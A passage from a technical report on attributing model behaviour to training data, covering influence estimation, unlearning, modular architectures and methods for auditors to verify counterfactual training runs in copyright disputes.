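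Patterns across whole formats were more stable. Worked examples and isolated facts were each more than twice as common in both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, so their average scores were close to zero.

When the researchers removed all the worked examples and retrained the model over eight passes through the data, it solved none of the 200 problems. It solved an average of 148 when they instead removed the same amount of text at random, and 126 when they removed the isolated facts. An auditor who added up the scores might conclude that the worked examples hardly mattered. The scores covered only 100 steps, so they were never meant to predict this result, and the worked examples shared the format of the test. But an audit of a whole source concerns this kind of large removal, and only retraining showed its effect.

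### Asking many questions at once

Each behaviour needs its own MAGIC query, which takes a lot of compute when many claimants each want a separate measure. Chen and colleagues reduce the compute by combining queries. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so one backward pass can measure any weighted mixture of behaviours. They run a limited number of well-chosen mixtures, each with an additional forward pass, and estimate the result for each behaviour from the mixture results.

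| Passes for 500 queries | CIFAR-10 classifier | Model fine-tuned on stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

These LDS figures are for the SPELL method and 1% removals. SPELL weights every query equally. A companion method, MAGE, is designed to recover the actual influence numbers, so it concentrates on queries with large influences. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE's overall error was only 16%, but its LDS was 0.34. An expert could therefore truthfully report a small overall error even if the results for most individual claimants were poor.

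With 50 passes, SPELL's scores are in the same range as those of the approximate methods, so SPELL is useful for finding leads but not for settling an individual claim. Claimants can sometimes avoid the problem by asking one question about all their works together. The average loss on all 194 works is a single behaviour, so one exact query would cover it.

### Which training stage was responsible

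Several companies may contribute to one product. If a hospital fine-tunes a company's model and the result is biased, each may blame the other. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) ask how the model would have behaved if one stage of its training had never happened.

Their estimator takes the change that each step in the stage made to the weights and the optimizer's state, and carries it forward through the remaining steps. It does this with a linear approximation that accounts for the learning rate, momentum and weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights. It then sums the effects of all the stage's steps. Because the calculation runs forwards, an analyst can reuse it for any behaviour, whereas MAGIC works backwards from one behaviour.

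To check the estimates, the researchers retrained models, skipping one of three stages each time. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and actual effects across individual test examples.

| Data | Stage 1 skipped | Stage 2 skipped | Stage 3 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

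Most of these results are strong, but the correlations show only that the estimator can identify which examples a stage affected most. Its estimate of the stage's total effect could still be wrong, and the hospital and its supplier would be arguing about that total.

The researchers also used the scores to look for the source of a bias. They divided a model's training on celebrity photographs into ten stages and scored each for how much it taught the model to associate blond hair with gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages weakened the association, and retraining without the lowest-scoring stage strengthened it.

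The method is least reliable for early stages of training, because the theoretical limit on its error grows exponentially with the number of steps that follow. Most copyright complaints concern pretraining, which is the first stage. The scores were also less useful for finding poisoned examples when the researchers spread those examples evenly through training, as a publisher's books might be. Nobody has shown that the method works on large models, and the paper warns against treating the scores as definitive evidence of individual fault.

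Skipping a stage also differs from removing data because it removes the training steps along with the text, so the counterfactual model gets less training overall.

### Records a developer would have to keep

All of these calculations need information that disappears unless the developer saves it during training. For models such as Llama and Qwen, outsiders have only the final weights, so Quirke and colleagues note that they can apply MAGIC only to fine-tuning they do themselves. A rule meant to make this evidence available later would have to require at least:

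- the contents of every batch in order, or the code and seed that can rebuild them
- the initial weights and the state of the random number generator
- the training code, the software versions and how the developer split the work among GPUs
- the optimizer, its settings and the learning rate at every step
- regular checkpoints that include the optimizer's state as well as the weights
- a log of restarts, skipped batches and changes of settings

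Lee and colleagues showed on a small scale that such records work. Their main run hit a time limit after 97% of its steps, and they resumed it deterministically from the saved weights, optimizer state, position in the data and random-number state. Nadkarni and colleagues found that larger runs, trained across many GPUs, are harder to repeat exactly. Deng and colleagues found that the errors from inexact repetition were small compared with those of the attribution methods, though they worked with much smaller models.

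Storing checkpoints costs very little compared with a $9 million training run. A checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 840 gigabytes if each weight and its two running averages are stored at four bytes apiece. A hundred checkpoints take 84 terabytes, which would cost about $1,700 a month at $20 per terabyte.

A developer could also record information during training for estimating influence later. *Traceprop*, by Nautiyal, saves a compressed gradient for each example and the name of its source file, so an auditor could later add up the influence scores for one publisher. In fine-tuning tests, this slowed training by 2.6% for a 1-billion-parameter model and 11.3% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. But these scores are only approximate, and they did no better than simpler methods in tests at finding planted backdoors and mislabelled examples.

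It seems sensible to require the records but not a smooth training recipe. The records cost little to keep, and they let an auditor retrain from a checkpoint, which works whether or not training was smooth. Requiring a smooth recipe could damage the model, as the arithmetic experiments showed. For short fine-tuning runs, a regulator could reasonably also ask for MAGIC scores and a few dozen retrained models to check them. Lee and colleagues used 48 for each of their main windows.

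If a developer loses the record of the data order, an auditor can still estimate a book's average effect by training new models, but nobody can work out what the original run would have produced without the book.

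## Models built or edited so that data can be taken out

A developer can prepare for questions about particular data before training starts, by designing the model to keep what it learns from each source in a separate part. The developer can then remove a source by deleting or retraining its part, which can answer those questions exactly. For a model that wasn't built this way, the main alternative to retraining is unlearning, which means editing the finished model until it resembles one that never had the data, but the results so far fall well short of retraining.

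### Splitting the training data

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a design called SISA. The developer divides the training data into groups called shards and trains a separate model on each, with no information passing between them. The models vote on how to classify a photograph. When someone asks for an item to be removed, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

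With 20 equal shards, that means retraining on about a twentieth of the data. If training all the shards took as much computing as the 70-billion-parameter run in the earlier estimate, removing one novel would cost about $450,000 instead of $9 million. The developer can cut the cost further by training each shard's model on one slice of data at a time and saving a checkpoint before adding each new slice. Retraining can then start from the checkpoint saved just before the slice that contained the item.

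Sharding saves less retraining as removal requests accumulate. If the developer had spread the 194 works in the authors' lawsuit at random over 20 shards, every shard would almost certainly contain at least one of them, so removing them all would mean retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stopped saving time at about three requests per shard. A developer who can guess which data people will want removed can reduce retraining by grouping that data, for example by putting all novels in one shard.

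Splitting the data can also make the system less accurate. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled removals 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting each model from one already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but SISA can't remove anything from that earlier training. A language model would probably lose accuracy too, because each part would learn from only a twentieth of the text.

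### Separate parts on a shared base

Later designs let the parts share most of what they learn. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on a trillion tokens of public web text. For each of seven other sources, including news, creative writing and computer code, they copied some of the model's layers and trained the copy on that source alone, while keeping the original frozen. The combined model has 37 billion parameters and eight parts, known as experts. A component called a router selects which experts to use for each token, and the developer can exclude a source by deleting its expert.

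A smaller version of FlexOlmo with four experts averaged 47.8 on 24 tests, compared with 36.9 for the public model. A similar model trained on the combined data scored 51.5 with twice as much computing as FlexOlmo, but 46.3 with the same computing and half the data. Keeping the sources apart therefore lowered the average score by at most about four points.

Deleting the news expert from the full model lowered its score on writing news but left unrelated scores largely unchanged. The public model's training text excluded anything a classifier had labelled as news, yet it scored 76.0 on writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full model. All seven sources together therefore added only 4.7 points, which roughly indicates how little a single newspaper might have contributed on this measure.

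In the basic version, each expert and its entry in the router depend only on that expert's source and the public model, so deleting both gives exactly the model that would have existed without that source. Shi and colleagues also describe an optional final step that adjusts all the router's entries together, which raised the full model's average from 51.3 to 52.4. After that step, the remaining entries still reflect the deleted expert. An auditor who wants an exact answer would have to repeat the step without that expert, which takes about 5 billion tokens of training.

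Seven removable sources are far too few for most claimants. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) treats each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. Each layer of its 1-billion-parameter model has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. For each article, a random-number generator seeded with the article's title picks 100 neurons from the pool to switch on. Facts that appear in only one article tend to be stored in that article's neurons, because other articles rarely disturb them. To remove an article, the developer stops using its combination of neurons.

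The edited model behaved much like one retrained without the article. Both lost facts that they could have learned only from that article and kept facts that other articles supported. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. The design didn't seem to make the model worse in general. Its average score on four standard tests was 0.560, compared with 0.555 for an ordinary model.

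The match with retraining is only approximate. The shared neurons learned from every article, and slightly more of an article's knowledge leaked into them when the researchers made the pool smaller. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that switching an article's neurons on and off could measure its effect, but leave it to future work to show that this is reliable. They also haven't tested whether the separation survives post-training. The developer has to choose the sources in advance, so if each publisher were one source, Mona Awad couldn't have only *Bunny* removed.

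### When removal is exact

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, set out conditions under which removal is exact. They work with image generators that have a frozen base model and one small add-on per source. A formula decides how much weight each add-on gets for a given request. Deleting an add-on gives exactly the model that the same procedure would have built without that source, provided that:

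- the base model and all other shared settings stay the same whichever sources are present
- each component depends only on its own source, the shared settings and its own random choices
- the model generates images using only the remaining components and a rule fixed in advance, and the order of the components makes no difference

These conditions rule out training a selector on all the sources to choose add-ons, because the selector would still reflect a source after that source is removed. When the researchers tried this, the selector's weights differed from those of the true counterfactual model for every image, even when the removed source was unrelated to the request.

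Their main test used nine invented sources (four artists and five characters). They made 72 removals for each of seven weighting formulas, and every resulting model was bit-for-bit identical to one assembled separately from the remaining components. Both models used the same stored components, so this didn't test whether retraining a component would reproduce it exactly.

Making removal exact didn't obviously reduce quality. When a prompt called for a named character in the style of a suitable artist, the best formula got both the character and the style right in 64% of images, compared with 21% for a single add-on trained on all nine sources. The researchers designed the task around prompts that need two sources, which favours their method, and its pictures matched the rest of the prompt slightly less well. In a second task, filling in missing parts of cabinets, the method succeeded on 47%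 of the images that needed two sources. That rose to 79% when the researchers chose the right sources by hand, so better automatic selection could improve the results considerably. The largest test had only 19 sources.

Because each removal takes so little compute, an auditor can also remove sources in combination to test whether an output is overdetermined. When Murata and colleagues added near-duplicates of two characters' sources, each character stayed in the picture if they removed either copy and disappeared only if they removed both.

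The guarantee doesn't cover the base model, Stable Diffusion XL. If its developer had trained it on an artist's work, deleting that artist's add-on would leave whatever the base model had learned.

### Exact answers about a different model

An exact result for a modular design doesn't give an exact result for an ordinary model trained on the same data. Take the model that predicts the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 20. Suppose a developer instead trains one model on the 2 and the 4 and another on the 6 and the 20, then averages their predictions. Both systems predict 8, but they respond differently to removals:

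| Number removed | Effect in the ordinary model | Effect in the two-part model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +1.33 | −0.5 |
| 6 | +0.67 | +3.5 |
| 20 | −4 | −3.5 |

The figures in the table are exact apart from rounding, yet removing the 4 raises the prediction in one design and lowers it in the other. A company that sells an ordinary model therefore can't answer a complaint about that model by building a modular version and deleting a source from it. The result might be a useful hint, like one from a small proxy model, but the company would need separate evidence that removing the source would affect both models similarly.

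In a modular design, the developer's choice of weighting formula also affects the measured credit. By changing only the formula, Murata and colleagues could divide the credit for a picture equally between two artists or shift it towards one of them. A developer that paid artists according to these measurements could therefore change each artist's share without retraining anything, so the specification should include the formula.

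### What unlearning aims for

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers can't add this kind of separation to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B. The alternative is to edit the model's weights.

Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning by its target. Training on an item and then unlearning it should produce the same distribution of models as never training on it at all. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, give a standard definition that allows a small difference. For any property that a model might have:

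P(unlearned model has it) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model has it) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. Here ε and δ set how much difference is acceptable. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, and 20% of retrained models would recite a certain passage, then between about 18% and 22% of unlearned models may recite it.

Because this definition compares distributions, it fits questions about a training process better than complaints about a particular product.

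Some methods called unlearning aim instead to stop a model from producing certain outputs. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression and argue that it can't replace removal. A filter that blocks every mention of *Bunny* doesn't change the underlying model, which might still write better fiction because it learned from the novel. Suppression can also block too much, because a model never trained on the novel might still know the plot from reviews.

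Removing data doesn't guarantee suppression either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed pictures. The dataset has no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it includes people's own photographs of him, and the model can still draw something very like Mickey.

Even methods that aim at removal usually lack a way to determine when to stop. Gradient ascent, a common approach, adjusts the weights to raise the model's loss on the unwanted text. The loss should rise only to the level it would have in a model retrained without that text. That level can differ for every passage and is unknown without retraining. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. When they applied a popular method called SCRUB to an image classifier, different images reached their targets at different times, and many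 then overshot them.

### How close edited models come to retrained ones

In their first test, Georgiev and colleagues retrained image classifiers without the unwanted images, then adjusted the original models to match the retrained models' outputs on a sample of images. The adjustment used less than 5% of the computing needed for retraining, and the edited models also behaved much like the retrained ones on images outside the sample. This suggests that a good edit exists and is easy to reach once the retrained models' outputs are known.

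They then used datamodels to predict the targets, which a real user wouldn't have. In a comparison of 100 edited models with 100 retrained ones, this method came close to retraining, whereas earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. But fitting the datamodels took between 1,000 and 40,000 training runs, which they left out of the main comparison because many removals can share them. Replacing the datamodels with TRAK cut the computation needed for the predictions by a factor of 1,000 but gave worse results.

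*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses unlearning to estimate which group of training images mattered most for a generated picture. It unlearns each group in turn and approximates how much less probable the picture becomes. The table shows how often each method picked the same top group as retraining did.

| Training images | Unlearning | Similarity between images | Time for unlearning | Time for retraining |
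|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 72.7% | 66.2% | 2 hours | 208 hours |
| Paintings, 16 styles | 45.6% | 33.8% | 9 hours | 46 hours |

Unlearning was much better than guessing, but on CIFAR-10 it was only modestly better than comparing images, which involves no counterfactual. With a different unlearning method, agreement on CIFAR-10 fell to 61.9%, so two experts could reach different answers just by choosing different methods. For the paintings, unlearning credited the wrong style more than half the time.

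Results for language models are more discouraging. Wei and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on their 8-billion-parameter model trained with inserted texts. They tried to remove half of the book passages and biographies that had appeared 256 times and keep the other half. The target was for the model to predict the removed texts only as well as a model trained without any insertions. No method reached that target without damaging the model elsewhere, and all three made it worse on the texts it was meant to keep. Passages that appear 256 times are presumably harder to remove than a novel that appears once or twice, but the damage to similar texts would be a problem in any dispute over one author's work.

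An edited model can also pass a test of its outputs while retaining much of what it supposedly forgot. A little more training can reveal this. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that further training on harmless text ideally wouldn't restore the removed content in a retrained model, but tends to restore it in an unlearned one. Ghosal and colleagues trained several models on part of the Harry Potter books and measured their loss on another part. A conventional model that had unlearned the books recovered within ten steps, whereas their own design relearned at about the same rate as a model that had never seen the books.

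*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports that models quickly recovered forgotten material after three common unlearning methods. Its own method resisted relearning better but didn't match retraining. Tests done straight after the edit can miss this difference. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), edited models had almost identical scores on the material they were supposed to forget, but some recovered more of it than others after further training.

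Traces can remain inside the model as well. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that supposedly forgotten information could still be decoded from a model's internal activity, and *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) finds that a model can pass output tests without resembling retrained models internally. These traces may not matter if the complaint is only about what a product writes today, but they matter more if customers can fine-tune the model, because its later behaviour could then differ from that of a model never trained on the data.

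Newer methods may be narrowing the gap. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed by its method didn't come back after training on harmless data, or while the researchers removed four topics in sequence. However, training on harmless data is an easier test than training on part of the removed text.

### Checking an edit without a retrained model

Even an auditor who trusts that the developer carried out the edit will find it hard to certify that the edited model matches the counterfactual one. The auditor could compare it with a model retrained without the data, but anyone who has the retrained model doesn't need the edited one. Research benchmarks avoid this problem by retraining in advance. *SHRED* (2026) lists three that supply a retrained model: TOFU, MUSE and Wei and colleagues' Hubble. An auditor examining a commercial product normally has no retrained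 model to compare against.

An auditor could reasonably check an unlearning method on a few cases and rely on it for the rest. Murata and colleagues did something like this in *GUDA*, where they trained a model on 60 painting styles but did the retraining for only 16 of them. Georgiev and colleagues found that scaling down their datamodels' predictions by about a tenth slightly improved the results for several kinds of removal set, which suggests that a correction learned from one set can carry over to others.

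For the 194 works in the authors' lawsuit, an auditor could retrain without each of ten randomly chosen works and use unlearning for the other 184. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the earlier table, ten runs would cost about $320,000, compared with $6.2 million for all 194. But ten works are too few to show that unlearning is highly reliable. Even if the edited model matched the retrained one all ten times, the method could still fail on up to about a quarter of works, at the usual 95% confidence level. Thirty matches out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10%. Training noise would also make each match hard to judge unless the auditor measured the loss on the work's own sentences.

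The test cases also have to resemble the case in dispute. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, finds that these models forget knowledge from pretraining more slowly than knowledge from fine-tuning. A method tested only on a model fine-tuned on a few extra documents could therefore pass and still fail on a novel that the model learned from during pretraining. Auditors may prefer the fine-tuning test because retraining then takes little compute.

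Another check needs no retraining. If the developer kept some comparable books out of the training data, the auditor can test whether the edited model predicts the unlearned book about as well as it predicts those. This works best if the developer chose the excluded books at random. Georgiev and colleagues note that a model reduced to random guessing would also pass such tests. The auditor would therefore have to check that the model had kept its other abilities.

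Bogen and colleagues doubt that even full retraining could settle causation in a copyright case. A developer might argue that a model trained without the plaintiff's work would have produced a similar output, which could suggest that the output was created independently. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect" because copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the data. They also consider the plaintiff's opposite argument flawed because of training noise.

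These objections are serious, but an auditor can reduce both problems by searching the data more thoroughly and repeating the training runs. Unlearning adds its own error, which the auditor can't measure without some retraining. In a dispute over one author's work, unlearning is therefore most useful for choosing which retraining experiments are worth paying for.

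## Whether an auditor can trust the comparison

All the methods described so far depend on the honesty of whoever runs them. The company under audit usually holds the training data, the code and the computers, and it benefits if the counterfactual model behaves just like the factual one. A dishonest company could secretly leave *Bunny* in the data for the second run, so that the two models would match and the novel would seem to have had no effect. A company could also, without lying, choose a comparison that was unlikely to show an effect.

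### Choices to settle before training starts

Four choices leave the most room for shaping the result:

| Choice | How it can hide an effect | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Removal set | Near-copies stay in the data and teach the model the same things | The rule for finding copies, and the list of items it finds |
| Number of seeds | Too few runs can't separate the effect from training noise | The number of runs, and the smallest effect they must be able to detect |
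| Behaviour measure | A general benchmark barely moves when one book is missing | The measure, the test items and the threshold |
| Scale | A small model lacks the ability in dispute | The size of the model, and evidence that results carry over to the real one |

A claimant can use the same choices to exaggerate a work's effect, for instance by removing every novel from the training data and presenting the result as the effect of a single novel.

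An auditor will find it harder to spot someone who runs several versions of the comparison and reports only the most convenient result. Suppose a book has a real effect, and each of five measures has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the measures err independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one misses the effect, and the company can report that one. If the book had no effect, a claimant could try 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false alarm rate, and would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to show an effect.

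An auditor can limit this by agreeing on a written plan with both sides before anyone trains a model, and by requiring the company to hand over every run, including the failed ones. The company can also give the auditor a hash of the data for each run. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character changes the code, so the company can't substitute different data later. If the plan calls for an average over seeds, the auditor should choose the seeds after receiving the hashes, so that the company can't try dozens and report only the best results. If the question is about the released model, the comparison has to use the original seed.

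A plan helps less if the company already knows how the experiment will turn out. Meta, for example, had tested the value of pirated books for its own purposes before any author sued it. The auditor should therefore ask to see earlier experiments and choose the measures independently. The auditor should probably also include one removal that everyone expects to matter, such as a text that appears hundreds of times in the data. If the experiment can't detect the effect of that removal, its failure to detect the effect of removing a novel is little evidence that the novel had no effect.

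### What the finished weights can't show

The auditor still has to check that the company left the item out. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting the new model's weights can't confirm this, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. For example, a model that predicts the mean of its training data will predict 8 whether it was trained on 2, 4, 6 and 20 or on 5, 7, 9 and 11, so an auditor who sees only the 8 can't tell whether the company used the 20.

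Something similar can happen at each step of training a neural network. The program averages the gradients of a batch of examples, and a different batch may have almost the same average. So even a log of the whole run can be misleading. An auditor would check the log by repeating some of the steps, allowing for small numerical differences between computers. But a company that had trained on *Bunny* could rewrite the log, replacing each batch that contained the novel with another that produced almost the same update.

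Thudi and colleagues tried this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, their substitute batches reproduced the original updates with an error of about one in a million. They also proved that substitution gets easier as batches grow. They conclude that a company can't use its weights or its log to prove it left something out. It can only show that it ran a particular process, and someone outside has to audit that process.

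They extend this to attribution, arguing that blaming particular data for a model's failure is ill-defined unless the training process rules out such substitutions. That seems too strong for the question here. The counterfactual model comes from running the same process without the item. A rewritten log describes a different process, in which someone picked the substitute because it copied the item's effect, so the log is no evidence that the model would have been the same without the item. The practical warning still holds, because an auditor who sees only the log can't tell whether someone has rewritten it.

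Later tests suggest that many forgeries would be caught. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that when existing forging methods replaced a whole batch, the errors were several orders of magnitude larger than those from honestly repeating the training step. When they replaced only one example in a batch, the results were inconsistent, and the error was sometimes close to that of an honest repeat. A dispute over one novel is more like replacing one example. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of unlearning that are designed to resist such forgery.

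### Checking a training transcript

If the auditor has to check the process, the company needs to supply more than a finished model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that it hand over a training transcript, which contains the training data, the code and settings, and checkpoints from throughout the run. The auditor then makes several checks:

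- The company must derive its seed from a hash of the whole dataset. This fixes the initial weights and the data order, so the company can't arrange either to suit a false story.
- Models briefly become unusually good at predicting text they have just trained on. The auditor tests each checkpoint for this, using a small sample of the text that the company says came just before it.
- The auditor looks for suspiciously large jumps in the weights between checkpoints.
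- The auditor retrains a few stretches of the run and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

With a 1% sample of the data, the new checks take about 1.3% as much computing as the training run, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues tested them on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. The checks caught transcripts that joined two different runs, transcripts with invented checkpoints, and runs that had skipped some of the declared data.

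The seed rule needs adjusting for a counterfactual audit. Removing *Bunny* changes the dataset's hash, so the second run would start from different weights and use a different data order. That is fine for estimating an average, but to answer a question about the released model, the company would have to reuse the seed from the original dataset. This should be safe as long as the auditor chose the removal set.

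A bigger problem is that transcripts are much better evidence that a company used the declared data than that it used nothing else. An auditor can't find a hidden text by testing what the model has just learned, because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. Repeating a stretch of training did expose hidden data in the experiments, even when that data made up only 5% of the stretch. But a company that hid a modest amount in a few stretches would probably escape detection, and according to the paper, the method "cannot yet detect copyright violations".

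An auditor should worry about hidden additions to the training data in the counterfactual run, but they know what is supposed to be missing. They could measure how well each checkpoint predicts *Bunny*, compared with similar novels that were never in the data, and look for a sudden improvement. This seems worth doing, although training on a novel once may leave only a faint trace, and the company could have used a paraphrase.

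Transcripts also don't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns partly from its own outputs, because the company can't commit to data that doesn't exist yet. The auditor must see confidential data and weights, so Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust.

### Training that repeats bit for bit

An auditor who repeats part of a training run normally gets slightly different weights because of rounding, so a forger could pass off small changes as rounding differences. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding 0.4 again gives 100, because the computer rounds down each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and combine them in different orders, so the same training step can give different results on different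 machines.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences from an entire pretraining run. They fixed the order of every sum, the order of the data and the way random numbers are generated. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for about four weeks. They released the data, the code, a hash for each step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer, including an Apple laptop, and should get exactly the same numbers.

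Forgery is far harder if the auditor can demand an exact match, because a batch that is merely close will fail. Thudi and colleagues assumed that an auditor has to tolerate small errors, and their substitute batches had small errors. An identical copy of the text would still pass, but then removing one copy would probably have made little difference anyway.

Exact repetition is also useful for answering questions about a particular model. No document appeared twice in the OPEN-1B run, so an auditor could restart from the checkpoint before a given document and repeat the rest of the run without it, with no noise from the hardware.

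The main drawback is that training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. If the slowdown were the same for the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate, each run would cost about $45 million instead of $9 million. The authors also had to train on much less text than they might have, and their model scores lower than a similar one trained on ten times as much. Checking every step takes at least as much computing as the original run, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

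An auditor who can use the same type of machine as the company doesn't need results to match across all hardware. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains small add-ons and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their system, the company seals its records before the auditor randomly picks steps to repeat.

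Random checks work well against widespread cheating but poorly against a single false step. If an auditor checks 10 steps out of 200, the chance of picking at least one false step is 5% when there is one, 23% when there are five and 41% when there are ten. A 100,000-token novel would fit easily into one step of the OPEN-1B run, which had 80,957 steps. An auditor who repeated a tenth of those steps would have only a 10% chance of picking the one that contained the novel.

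Xia and colleagues tried to make audits more likely to catch false steps by concentrating on steps with unusual losses or weight changes. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the false steps used the wrong learning rate. But skipped updates rarely looked unusual, and targeting made one audit for them take 38% longer. The researchers also used their knowledge of which steps were false to decide how many to check, which a real auditor couldn't do.

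Developers have their own reasons to want exact repetition. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues in work with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, describes comparing training runs bit by bit to find faults in large-scale training. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers have extended exact repetition to reinforcement learning, and that the slowdown from running a model this way has fallen from about 62% to 34%.

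### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing secret inputs, such as a model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced an output, that each training update followed from the declared data, and that a training run had a given property. A proof of every update would come closest to what an audit needs, because the auditor could confirm which dataset produced the counterfactual model without seeing the data.

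Proving a whole pretraining run is still impractical for large language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image classifier. At that rate, the 80,957 steps of OPEN-1B would take more than two years, even before allowing for the larger model. Fine-tuning is more practical to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days. Checking the combined proof takes a fraction of a second.

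Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving only the model's loss on a chosen text. The company first commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses the text, and the company proves the loss without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. In the notation used earlier, this certifies the behaviour measure φ, so it would stop a company from reporting false test results. The company could still test the wrong model, because the proof does not show that the model came from training on D without S.

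Another approach is to use secure hardware, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer and signs a statement of which software was loaded. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that full training inside older secure hardware, which is built into CPUs, is often impractical, and uses that hardware to spot-check work done on faster GPUs. Nvidia's H100 GPUs have a secure mode, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that it left the GPU's memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected. The newer Blackwell generation protects both, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

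Because a signed statement about the software doesn't cover the data, the approved program would also have to compute a hash of everything it trained on, and someone would have to check those files for *Bunny*. The company must set this up before training starts, so it could work for a new counterfactual run but not for a model that already exists.

| Method | Largest model in these tests | Overhead | Main weakness for an audit |
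|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcript | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining | Can miss small hidden additions |
| Exactly repeatable pretraining | 1.61 billion | About 5 times slower | Full assurance requires repeating every step |
| Exact replay of fine-tuning | 14 billion | Depends on how many steps the auditor repeats | Can easily miss one false step |
| Proof of a model's test score | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations | Doesn't show what data trained the model |

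These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. For a large pretrained model, an auditor would currently have to use a transcript and rerun parts of the training, and a small deception might still go undetected.

### Manipulated attribution scores

Attribution scores need checking as well, especially if payments depend on them. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) showed that someone could deliberately change the results of influence functions. The experiments used logistic regression, and the paper leaves large models to future work.

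The people supplying data may also have a motive to cheat. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which several organisations train one model together without sharing their raw data. A single participant could greatly inflate its measured contribution, and most of the honest participants' shares fell. The model did not become less accurate, so monitoring its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

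If a group of hospitals or publishers divided its income according to such scores, it would need to check the contributions as well as the arithmetic. An auditor should recompute important scores from the original data and test large ones by retraining on data that someone has inspected.

### What outsiders can test by themselves

Many claimants get no cooperation from the developer and can only use the product. The best-known test they can try is membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tests it on models built with Google's and Amazon's services. A typical version measures the model's loss on a text and treats an unusually low loss as a sign that the developer trained the model on that text.

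*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference tests aren't sound evidence that a model was trained on a particular text. A court would want to know the false-positive rate, meaning how often the test would wrongly indicate that a developer had used the text. To measure that rate, someone has to run the test on counterfactual models, which are trained in the same way but without the text. The claimant doesn't have those models.

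Zhang and colleagues find problems with each of the other ways researchers have tried to estimate the rate. Comparing an old article with ones published after the model's training data ends is unreliable because newer articles cover different events. Comparing articles from just before and just after that date reduces the difference, but this method works for very few texts, and the developer may have collected the source's articles much earlier than that date.

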